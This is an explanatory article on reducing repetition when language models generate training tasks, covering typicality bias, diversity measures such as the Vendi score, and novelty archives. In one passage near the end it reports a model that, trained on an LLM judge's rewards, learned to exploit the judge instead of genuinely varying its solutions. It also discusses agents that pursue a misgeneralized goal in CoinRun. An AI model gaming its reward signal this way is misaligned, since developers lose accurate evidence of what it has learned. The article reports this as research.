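# Quality-diversity search and novelty archives for language-model task generation

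## Why language models repeat themselves when they write tasks

In automatic task generation, a language model writes the exercises, problems and simulated environments on which AI systems train. A *task* is a goal for an agent or model together with the means to attempt and check it, and can take the form of a text, a program, or a simulated environment with a reward. The language model that proposes new tasks is the *generator*. Generators tend to repeat themselves, returning a small stock of ideas in slightly different words when sent the same request many times. Novelty archives and quality-diversity search are two of the main techniques for reducing this repetition. A novelty archive is a stored collection of past tasks that developers use to keep new tasks from resembling old ones. Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that are each good and that differ from one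 another. Both techniques come from evolutionary computation, a field that finds solutions by repeated variation and selection, and both predate today's language models.

### The parts of a task

A complete task for an agent in a simulated world has four parts. Suppose the goal is for a four-legged robot to push a crate through a doorway. The description states this goal in a sentence. The environment code is a program that builds the room, places the robot, the crate and the wall, and computes how everything moves. The reward is a number that the program returns at each moment, here how much closer the crate has come to the doorway, so that partial progress counts. The success check is a yes-or-no test of whether the crate is beyond the wall after sixty seconds. The check is separate from the reward because an agent could earn most of the reward by pushing the crate to the threshold and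 stopping there.

In *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025) had a language model write Python exercises, each with a description, a reference solution and at least five tests to check whether a solution succeeds. Each request named a theme, such as cooking, and a programming concept, such as loops.

Developers use language models to write tasks because training uses up many tasks and people write them slowly. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, put the cost of 1,000 short candidate texts at about 50 US cents. Getting varied tasks is harder. When Nguyen and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-235B-A22B for fifty exercises on one theme and concept, they got the equivalent of about eight distinct usable ones, according to an automated measure. Human experts sorted the output of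 a prompt that added "think step by step" into about nine groups.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To count repeats, researchers need a measure of similarity that ignores wording. Most use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text, with texts of similar meaning getting similar lists. A separate model produces the embedding. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which several of the studies below use, produces 1,536 numbers for each text.

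*Cosine similarity* compares two such lists by the angle between them. It multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lengths: cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|). The result is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles. Take invented embeddings of only three numbers, each of length 1, so that the division changes nothing:

- "push a crate through a doorway": (0.8, 0.6, 0)
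- "shove a box through a gate": (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- "balance on a moving platform": (0, 0.6, 0.8)

The two pushing tasks have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The crate task and the balancing task have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

A *near-duplicate* is a task whose similarity to an earlier one exceeds a set threshold. Lingo and Chhajer use a threshold of 0.85 and say such a filter catches pairs like "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel", which share no words. The threshold is a convention, and how strongly a given similarity score indicates duplication depends on what else the texts share.

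### Independent draws from an uneven distribution

Developers usually split the generation of a large set of tasks across many calls to the model, because quality falls when one call must produce too many. The model's only input in each call is the prompt, which contains no earlier output unless the developer adds it. Two hundred calls with the same prompt are therefore two hundred independent draws from the same probability distribution.

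Generating each task independently causes little repetition by itself. If a generator chose evenly among 1,000 ideas, 200 calls would still yield about 181 different ones. The repetition comes mainly from some ideas being much more likely than others. An idea with a probability of one in 20 appears about ten times in 200 calls, while an idea with a probability of one in 10,000 appears in only about 2% of 200-call runs. Lingo and Chhajer tested 200 batches of five and found late near-duplicates of early items at rates from 4% for packaging ideas to 34% for exam questions.

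*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how heavily a language model's output distribution can concentrate on a few outputs. In one dataset of stories by GPT-4, 59% open with "Once upon a time". When asked to name a random city in the world, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso, Chile, though thousands of other cities would have been equally correct.

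### Typicality bias

Part of the steepness comes from the way developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They start from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. They then fine-tune it on example answers, and after that train it on human preferences: people compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and the language model learns to score well on the reward model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace a loss of variety to the verdicts themselves. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If annotators share that taste, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x contains an extra term:

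r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's true quality, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model assigns to the answer, used as a proxy for how typical the text is, and ε is noise. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers scores higher.

Preference training maximises this reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is then

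π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When answers are equally good, only the power γ changes their relative probabilities, and it exceeds 1 whenever α is positive. Suppose a base model gives three equally good task ideas probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With γ = 2, these become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With γ = 5, the most likely idea rises to 0.92 and the third falls below 0.01. Task writing is exposed to this effect because many possible tasks are about equally good, so typicality determines which ones the model is more likely to write.

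Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters favor more typical answers. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The coefficient for typicality, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. The paired answers could still differ in clarity and completeness, so α may partly reflect real differences in quality.

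A second experiment limits how much annotators' taste for the familiar can explain. Zhang and colleagues had 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 models from successive stages of training continue poems, and scored variety as one minus the mean cosine similarity. The base model scored 45.4%, the version fine-tuned on example answers 20.8%, and the version that then had preference training 10.8%. Each stage roughly halved the variety, and annotators' preferences can explain only the second halving. Fine-tuning on examples does not always narrow the output, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models come out too varied and others too uniform, depending on the model and the dataset. A taste for the familiar also explains Valparaíso poorly, since it would favour Paris or Tokyo.

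### Verbalized Sampling

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for several answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. A model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that when it is asked for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical response is a distribution that resembles the one the base model learned. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for US states this way, its stated probabilities were close to the frequencies of state names in a large pretraining corpus, whereas direct requests kept returning California and Texas. On poems, stories and jokes, measured variety was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests.

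The contribution of the probabilities is disputed. Human raters in the same study scored pairs of jokes for dissimilarity on a scale from 1 to 4. Direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for a list 2.93, and the version with probabilities 3.01, so asking for a list accounted for nearly all of the gain. The probabilities mattered more for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers in one call. On simple questions with many valid answers, with up to fifty answers allowed, GPT-4o gave 89.8% of the valid answers with the plain request and 84.3% with the one that used probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two results were within about a point of each other. With either request, the benefit is limited to a single call or conversation, because a new call starts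 with no record of earlier answers.

### Similarity between models

Switching between models may not prevent repetition, because different models often give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. It used 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as a request for a social media page's motto, and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model from a different developer at the top of that range. Randomly paired answers from the whole pool, mostly to different requests, had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

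Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to different requests are the wrong comparison, because any two replies to one request share a topic and a format. Using answers supplied by Jiang and colleagues, they measured the similarity of pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than it appears from the raw numbers. At the low end of the range between models, answers from different models are no more similar than answers that express different ideas. Neither study includes human answers for comparison.

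Counting ideas directly avoids the threshold problem. Fifteen newer models from three companies wrote 750 metaphors for time, and Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, compared with 90.2% of answers from 43 of the models in the original study. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people also compare time to rivers. Still, a developer who rotates among models should expect many of the same common ideas to recur, along with many rarer ones.

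### Temperature and wording

Developers usually raise the temperature when they want more variety. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula, which raises each probability Q to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature t above 1 flattens the distribution. In theory, setting t = γ exactly reverses typicality bias and would restore the three task ideas above to probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

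Temperature acts on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most tokens in a task description determine its wording. Suppose one early token decides between two ideas with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. At a temperature of 1.5, the model still picks the likelier idea 88% of the time, while small shifts at a hundred later tokens give nearly every text different wording. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) separates the idea of an answer from its phrasing and, citing earlier work by Peeperkorn and colleagues, reports that a higher temperature varies both but mostly the phrasing.

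Much higher temperatures produce nonsense. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models and found a few high-probability tokens followed by a long tail that mixes valid and invalid continuations. Raising the temperature moves probability from the top tokens to the tail, but much of it goes to invalid continuations. Rules that cut off the tail discard valid continuations too, and these losses compound. If a rule keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of twenty choice points, only about 12% of the valid texts remain possible. Jiang and colleagues tried one such rule, min-p, at a temperature of 2.0, and 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

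Studies disagree on whether raising the temperature makes output more varied. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found no consistent relation between temperature and variety of meaning, and at a temperature of 2.0 some model families produced fragmented text with unexpectedly little variety. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that measured variety did rise with temperature, but reasoning in English at 2.0 only matched the variety from reasoning in a mix of languages at 1.0. Raising the temperature therefore helps somewhat but makes text less coherent. Some services also don't offer the setting, and Lingo and Chhajer could not test it because their version of gpt-5-mini lacked it.

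Rewording the prompt has a similar limit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five phrasings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five spread the embeddings more widely, and the strongest cut the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

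### What sameness costs the learner

A learner that trains on near-copies practises few skills however many tasks it completes, and it may come to rely on whatever the copies share. If every generated doorway is on the left, a robot can succeed by always turning left, but it will fail when the doorway is on the right. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition maths questions with each of several prompting methods, then fine-tuned three small Qwen models on the results. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% without this training, 30.6% after training on questions from direct requests, and 37.5% after training on questions from the multi-turn form of Verbalized Sampling. The prompts may also have changed the quality of the questions, so the difference can't be attributed to variety alone.

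Developers use three kinds of remedy for repetition across calls. The first is an archive of past tasks, which makes up for the generator's lack of memory between calls. Developers either show the generator earlier tasks in its prompt or filter out new tasks that are too similar to them. The second is a model of interestingness, a language model that judges whether a proposed task is new and worth learning, given the tasks already known. The third is quality-diversity search, which divides possible tasks into a grid of types and looks for good tasks in every part of the grid, including types the generator would rarely produce unprompted.

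## How the variety of a set of tasks is measured

Researchers compare these remedies using several measures of how varied a set of tasks is. Some average the similarities between pairs of tasks, some count the types of task in the set, and the Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct tasks. In the formulas below, n is the number of tasks, s_ij is the similarity of tasks i and j, and the distance between them is 1 − s_ij.

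The example used throughout is a set of four tasks, with "push a crate through a doorway" and "climb a ladder to the roof" each appearing twice. Suppose the crate and ladder texts have a similarity of 0, and two copies of the same text have a similarity of 1. Most people would say the set holds two different tasks.

### Measures built from pairs

The near-duplicate rate is the share of near-duplicates in a set, for a similarity threshold t:

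near-duplicate rate = (number of tasks i with s_ij > t for some earlier task j) / n

With t = 0.85, the second crate task and the second ladder task count as near-duplicates, so the rate is 50%. Some researchers compare each task with all the others, including later ones. All four tasks then have a near-duplicate, and the rate is 100%. Published rates are therefore comparable only when they use the same counting rule.

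The mean distance to the nearest neighbour needs no threshold:

mean nearest-neighbour distance = (1/n) Σ_i min_{j≠i} (1 − s_ij)

Every task in the example has an exact copy, so the result is 0, the lowest possible value. It would also be 0 for fifty different tasks that each appeared twice, because the formula uses only each task's closest match.

The mean pairwise distance averages 1 − s_ij over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For example, if two of the six pairs in a set of four tasks have a distance of 0 and the other four have a distance of 1, the mean is 0.67. *More Is Not More* (2026) points out that this average does not depend on the size of the set, which makes it convenient for comparing a small sample with a large one. However, a few close repeats barely change it when there are thousands of other pairs.

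Word-overlap scores compare texts without an embedding. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the texts have a and b words,

ROUGE-L = 2L / (a + b)

The crate and ladder texts have six words each and share only "a", so they score 2/12, or 0.17. BLEU compares runs of one to four consecutive words. With p_k as the share of k-word runs in one text that also occur in the other,

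BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where B lowers the score of a text that is shorter than the one it is compared with. The crate and ladder texts have no two-word run in common, so their BLEU score is 0. Researchers first used both scores to compare machine translations or summaries with reference texts. To score a whole set, they average over pairs of texts in the set, a procedure that *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes; with BLEU the result is known as Self-BLEU. For the four example tasks the averages are 0.44 with ROUGE-L and 0.33 with BLEU. A higher average means less variety.

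Word overlap can underestimate or overestimate how similar two tasks are. "Push a crate through a doorway" and "shove a box through a gate" describe nearly the same task, but their ROUGE-L score is only 0.5 and their BLEU score is 0. "Pull a crate through a doorway" differs from the first by one word and scores 0.83 with ROUGE-L, though a robot that has learned to push may be unable to grip and pull.

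### Clusters and cells

Counting clusters comes closer to what people usually mean by the number of different tasks. *More Is Not More* starts with each text as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are most similar on average. It stops when no two clusters have an average similarity above 0.65, and the measure is the number of clusters left. The example set ends with two clusters.

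A cluster count is most meaningful when the texts form separate groups. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) looked for groups in embedded synthetic datasets by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. The best fit typically used about as many distributions as the embedding has dimensions, and further checks suggested that the data had no discernible clusters. Without separate groups, the count depends mostly on the threshold.

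Coverage relies on categories chosen in advance. A *descriptor* is the set of features by which a researcher sorts tasks into types, and a *cell* is one combination of their values:

coverage = (number of cells with at least one task) / (number of cells)

Suppose the descriptor has two features, the main movement (push, climb, balance or throw) and the setting (indoors or outdoors). The grid then has eight cells. The crate tasks fill one and the ladder tasks another, so coverage is 25%.

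The cells can also be the entries of a list. In *RoboGene*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had several methods write 900 robot tasks each and counted how many of 118 listed manipulation skills each set included. Their own system covered 108 skills, or 91.5%. GPT-4o covered 25.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.6% and human experts 17.7%. The system picks rarely used skills from the same list and puts them in the prompt, so much of its lead comes from targeting the skills being counted. The study also shows that coverage is a poor measure of task quality. A rule-based method covered 48.4% of the skills, but people operating the robots remotely succeeded at its tasks only about 48% of the time.

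### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts a measure from ecology. Ecologists measure a forest's diversity by its effective number of species, which is the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. A forest split equally among ten species has an effective number of ten. If one of the ten accounts for nearly all the trees, the effective number is close to one.

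Tasks do not come sorted into species, and two tasks can be partly alike. Friedman and Dieng therefore put all the similarities into a table K with n rows and n columns, divide it by n, and compute its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_n. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a list of numbers whose direction it leaves unchanged. Here the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of species shares:

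Vendi score = exp(−Σ_i λ_i log λ_i), with 0 log 0 counted as 0

For the four example tasks, K has the rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying K by the list (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (2, 2, 0, 0), which is double the original list, so 2 is an eigenvalue of K. Multiplying K by (0, 0, 1, 1) also doubles the list, while multiplying it by (1, −1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, −1) gives all zeros. The eigenvalues of K are therefore 2, 2, 0 and 0, and dividing them by n = 4 gives ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is log 2, and its exponential is 2, the number of different tasks in the set.

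The score runs from 1, when all tasks are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. Writing each example task fifty times instead of twice would leave the score at 2. Ninety crate tasks and ten ladder tasks would score 1.38, because the set is mostly one task. Sets with two, four and eight equally large groups of identical tasks score 2, 4 and 8, so the score doubles when the number of groups doubles. The average distance between two randomly drawn tasks rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 across the same sets.

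*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces a family of scores, (Σ_i λ_i^q)^(1/(1−q)), with an adjustable order q that controls how much rare tasks count. The original Vendi score is the limit as q approaches 1. For the ninety crate tasks and ten ladder tasks, an order of 0.5 gives 1.60 and an infinite order gives 1.11. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because they respond to rare items, and an infinite order for detecting duplicates.

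Some evidence suggests that the Vendi score matches human judgement. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), people compared sets of proposals written by groups of language models, and the score agreed with the majority 87% of the time, more often than the other automatic measures did.

### How a ranking can change

The measures can rank the same two sets in opposite orders. One such pair is the example above, called the paired set, and a set of four different tasks in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5, called the spread set.

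| Measure | Paired set | Spread set | More varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.50 | Paired |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.50 | Spread |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 2.9 | Spread |
| Near-duplicate rate, threshold 0.85 | 50% | 0% | Spread |
| Near-duplicate rate, threshold 0.45 | 50% | 75% | Paired |
| Clusters, threshold 0.65 | 2 | 4 | Spread |
| Clusters, threshold 0.45 | 2 | 1 | Paired |

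The paired set has the higher mean pairwise distance because crates and ladders are far apart, while the spread set has the higher Vendi score because it contains no copies. Changing only the threshold reverses the ranking by near-duplicates and the ranking by clusters. Lingo and Chhajer report that different measures also give reversed rankings on real generated data.

Coverage depends in the same way on the size of the cells, which Friedman and Dieng note must be chosen for any grid. Suppose a researcher sorts crate tasks by how far the crate must travel, from 0 to 16 metres. One set has tasks at 1, 3, 5 and 7 metres, and another has two tasks at 1 metre and two at 15. With cells 2 metres wide, the first set covers 50% of the cells and the second covers 25%. With cells 8 metres wide, the first set still covers 50%, but the second covers 100%.

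Changing the embedding model has had less effect in published checks. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) recomputed Vendi scores for ideas from Qwen3-8B with five embedding models and reached the same main conclusions. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their comparison of prompt wordings with a second embedding model, the rewordings still beat the plain prompt in 82% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the wording, against 80% to 92% with the original model. The scores themselves vary more between embedding models than the ranking of methods does. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) therefore compares Vendi scores only when they come from the same embedding model. *PLDiv* (2026) reports that on story completion, some measures track human ratings better than others.

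These checks replace one general-purpose text embedding with another. Because these models are trained on similar data, they probably fail to detect some of the same differences between tasks, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they capture what matters in a task. A stricter test is to describe the tasks by something other than their text.

### Task texts and tool sets in AgentMercury

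*AgentMercury* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) reports such a test on 43,300 generated office tasks. Each takes place in one of 4,326 simulated companies, where an agent uses tools such as email, customer records and billing to investigate a problem and correct the data.

Jeong and Yoon made one map of the tasks using TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in the other texts. The map showed distinct clumps, but they had little to do with what the tasks were about. Jeong and Yoon divided the map into nine clusters, and all nine had nearly the same mix of tasks, with customer-record tasks making up 53% to 61% of each. They made another map by representing each task as a list of 750 ones and zeros that recorded which tools the agent could use. On that map, the same tasks separated clearly into customer records, billing, project management and support.

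The text measures also gave conflicting results. The mean similarity between two tasks was only 0.13, which suggests a very varied collection. But the median similarity between a task and its nearest neighbour was 0.83, and 8.3% of tasks had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.99. Jeong and Yoon attribute these near-duplicates to templates that recur across companies. Each company has ten tasks, and they estimate that about 78% of near-duplicate pairs would come from the same company if that were the cause, but only 17% did.

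They conclude that the real variety of the collection comes from its tools. The map only partly supports this, because the separation is largely built in. Every company has the same ten core tools, and each additional resource, such as billing, adds four tools for searching, listing, reading and updating records. Billing tasks stand apart from support tasks on the map because they come with billing tools. An agent may still solve both with the same routine of searching for a record, reading it and changing a field.

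### Varied levels with a fixed goal

A set of tasks can score well on every text measure even if an agent learns very little from it. Suppose a generator writes a hundred levels of a video game, set in a jungle, a space station, a flooded mine and so on, and any two descriptions have a similarity of 0.2. No two levels count as near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.85. The mean distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.8, clustering at a threshold of 0.65 gives one hundred clusters, and the Vendi score is about 63. The levels would also fill a grid of themes quickly.

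Now suppose the code for every level puts the goal at the far right. An agent can then earn every reward by going right. A researcher could expose this problem by computing the Vendi score with a different similarity, equal to 1 when two goals are in the same place and 0 otherwise. The same hundred tasks would then score 1, the lowest possible value.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. A program builds each level from a random seed, so the supply of different levels is practically unlimited. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still handled the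 obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what earned the reward in training. They observe that "diversity of a different sort is needed", since the training levels were already varied but always had the coin at the far right.

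Langosco and colleagues ran two further tests of what the agents had learned. An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so they estimated how often that would happen if the coin were invisible. The trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this estimate predicted. In training, the coin lay next to a wall, so "go to the wall" would have worked as well as "go right". When they let agents pass through the wall, the agents kept moving right in all 114 cases where they reached it.

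Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomising more levels helped further. In the imagined set of a hundred levels, moving the goal in two of them would raise the Vendi score for goal position only from 1 to about 1.1. So even when a measure uses the right feature, a tiny change in its value can accompany a large change in what an agent learns.

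The amount of variation an agent needs differs between games. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze game where Langosco and colleagues hid cheese in a region around the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023) shows how easily a success rate can mislead. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and the agent often kept moving right, past the coin.

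### Wording, theme, structure and skill

CoinRun is easier to understand if variety is divided into four levels. The table shows how the crate task might change at each.

| Level | Example of a change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Shove a box through a gate" | Shared words, with ROUGE-L or BLEU |
| Theme | The crate becomes a sled in the snow | Embeddings of the text, or a grid of topics |
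| Structure | The doorway moves to the left, or the robot must first open a door | Features of the code, such as goal position, available tools or order of steps |
| Skill | The crate blocks the way and the robot must jump over it | Labels for the skills needed, or how an agent trained on other tasks performs |

A set of tasks can vary in one respect but not in another. The hundred levels above differ in wording and theme but share their most important structural feature. AgentMercury's tasks differ in structure, since they offer different tools, but they may require much the same skill. Researchers can also measure variety separately for different parts of a task. For tasks in which a model calls software functions, *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) scores the variety of the values passed to each function, such as city names, apart from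 the variety of the request's phrasing.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, studied solutions to maths problems rather than tasks. They asked people whether two correct solutions used the same approach, and found that measures of word overlap and embedding distance often got this wrong. Solutions with different approaches could score as similar because they repeated the conditions and setup of the same problem. Light rewording could make solutions with the same approach score as further apart than solutions with different approaches. The standard measures could usually tell a set with one approach from a set with two, but did much worse at telling two from three. Generated tasks that follow a template are open to the same errors, because the template supplies much of the text.

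A set of tasks can also vary more in theme than in skill, or the reverse. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two sets of maths problems. For DiversePersona, they used 10,000 invented characters to vary the subject matter but only 100 example problems. For DiverseReason, they used 100 characters and 10,000 example problems, so the reasoning varied more than the subject matter. In samples of 10,000 problems, DiversePersona had the higher Vendi score on text embeddings, 24.5 to 22.0. But a small model trained on DiverseReason did much better on unfamiliar tests, scoring 54.8 against 38.2. These test scores are accuracy as a percentage of that of a model trained on the full pool of generated problems.

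Jung and colleagues kept the Vendi formula but changed what it compares. They had a small language model process each problem with its solution and computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that example would shift the model's parameters. Two problems count as similar if they would shift the parameters in the same direction, whatever their subject. This version, G-Vendi, scored DiverseReason higher, 63.2 to 51.9. Across many training sets of 100,000 maths problems, Jung and colleagues also compared each measure's ranking of the sets with the ranking of the trained models on unfamiliar tests. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.74 for variety of word pairs, 0.75 for the Vendi score on embeddings, 0.81 for variety of skills as labelled by language models, and 0.90 for G-Vendi. Text measures are therefore informative about a set of problems, but measures closer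 to skill are more so. However, G-Vendi needs worked solutions, and these experiments covered only written problems, so they don't show how well it would work for simulated environments.

A measure can also lose its value once a system optimises for it. Lee and colleagues examined a training method that rewards a model for solutions with little word overlap. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way used an average of 1.52 distinct approaches in sixteen correct solutions, compared with 1.79 after training without that reward. They then used a language model to judge the approaches and based the reward on its judgments. The judge had agreed with human labels 85% of the time, but during training the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of broadening its approaches.

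## Archives of past tasks, in the prompt and in the filter

The most direct remedy for repetition across calls is a *task archive*, a stored collection of the tasks made so far. Adding past tasks or a summary of them to the prompt is a form of *steering*, or changing the prompt so that the generator proposes different tasks. A *filter* is a rule that rejects a task after the generator has written it, for example because it is too similar to a stored one.

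### Novelty search

The novelty archive comes from novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley describe in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The usual approach scores each network by how close to the exit its robot ends up, then makes slightly altered copies of the best networks. Their mazes had dead ends close to the exit, so this score rewarded robots for getting stuck. Novelty search ignores the exit and scores each network by how much its robot's behaviour differs from behaviours already seen. It took significantly fewer trials than the usual approach to find networks that reached the exit.

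The score is the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours:

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ_{i=1..k} dist(x, μ_i)

Here μ_i is the i-th nearest behaviour to x among the current population and the archive, and the researcher chooses k by experiment. For maze robots, the distance between two behaviours can be the distance between the robots' stopping points. A behaviour enters the archive permanently if its novelty exceeds a set minimum. The networks with the highest novelty become the parents of the next generation. Lehman and Stanley argue that a random walk would drift back to places it has already visited, and that the archive keeps the search from doing so.

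The same formula works for task descriptions, with 1 minus cosine similarity as the distance. Suppose the archive holds "push a crate through a doorway" and "balance on a moving platform", and the generator proposes "shove a box through a gate". With the invented embeddings used earlier, the new task's distances from these two are 0.04 and 0.52. Its novelty is 0.28 with k = 2 and 0.04 with k = 1. A near-duplicate filter with a similarity threshold of 0.85 is equivalent to requiring a minimum novelty of 0.15 with k = 1, so it would reject the new task.

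Lehman and Stanley's novelty search compares what the robots did, so two very different networks count as the same if their robots stop in the same place. Most archives for language models instead compare the text of tasks, so they can accept a hundred differently themed levels that all have the goal at the far right.

Language models also let developers target a specific gap in an archive. A developer who finds that an archive has no throwing tasks can ask the generator for one. Lehman and Stanley note that novelty search cannot deliberately enter an empty region, because nobody knows in advance which network would produce the missing behaviour. It can only alter networks that are already unusual and observe the resulting behaviour.

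Larger archives help novelty search but slow it down. *BR-NS* (2021) compared archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 behaviours for a simulated robot in a maze, and the larger ones appeared to reduce cycling back to old behaviours. The average time to compute novelty rose almost fourfold from the smallest to the largest. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022) gives the computation required as proportional to |A| log |A| for an archive of |A| items, and concludes that in practice the archive needs a size limit. Comparing embeddings takes so little computation that a language-model archive can grow large before this matters, though it runs out of space in the prompt much sooner.

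### What the prompt can hold

The simplest way to steer the model is to put the entire history of tasks in the prompt. In *ASPERA*, Coca, Gaynor and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write tasks for a digital assistant in a simulated company, such as cancelling tomorrow's second meeting with Alice if she has declined. They appended all earlier tasks to the prompt and told the model to write something new. A developer could also tell the model what to focus on, such as tasks that involve coordinating several people's schedules, and delete repetitive tasks by hand.

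Coca and colleagues made 250 tasks this way, some with requests written by people. They used all three measures together, and their main experiments test how well models solve the tasks, so we don't know how much the history contributed. They also warn that models do not always follow instructions to avoid repetition, and that such instructions can fail in long runs.

Listing every past task in the prompt is practical only for a small archive. The ten sample requests in the *ASPERA* study average about 19 words, so 250 requests of that length take up nearly 5,000 words. The *Self-Instruct* dataset (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) contains 52,445 instructions averaging 15.9 words, so listing them all would add more than 800,000 words to every prompt.

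Wang and colleagues instead showed the generator a small random sample of tasks. They started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, and used GPT-3 to produce more. Each prompt contained eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model. The model was meant to follow these examples rather than avoid them, but they still helped vary the output, because they changed from call to call and so the calls no longer sampled from a single distribution.

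A developer can also choose which past tasks to show the generator. Including the most recent tasks discourages it from repeating itself immediately. Including the tasks most similar to a chosen one, as OMNI-EPIC (described below) does, shows it what already exists nearby. Both methods leave the rest of the archive out of the prompt, so the generator may repeat something from much earlier. A summary can instead describe the whole archive briefly, for example by giving the number of tasks in each category and noting which categories are crowded and which are nearly empty. Its usefulness depends on how well the categories divide up the tasks.

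### Rejecting near-duplicates

*Self-Instruct* is also an early example of a filter. Wang and colleagues added a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every existing instruction was below 0.7. This rule has the weaknesses of word overlap described earlier. With the crate task in the pool, it would admit "shove a box through a gate" and reject "pull a crate through a doorway". Later systems mostly compare embeddings, which fixes the first error but not necessarily the second.

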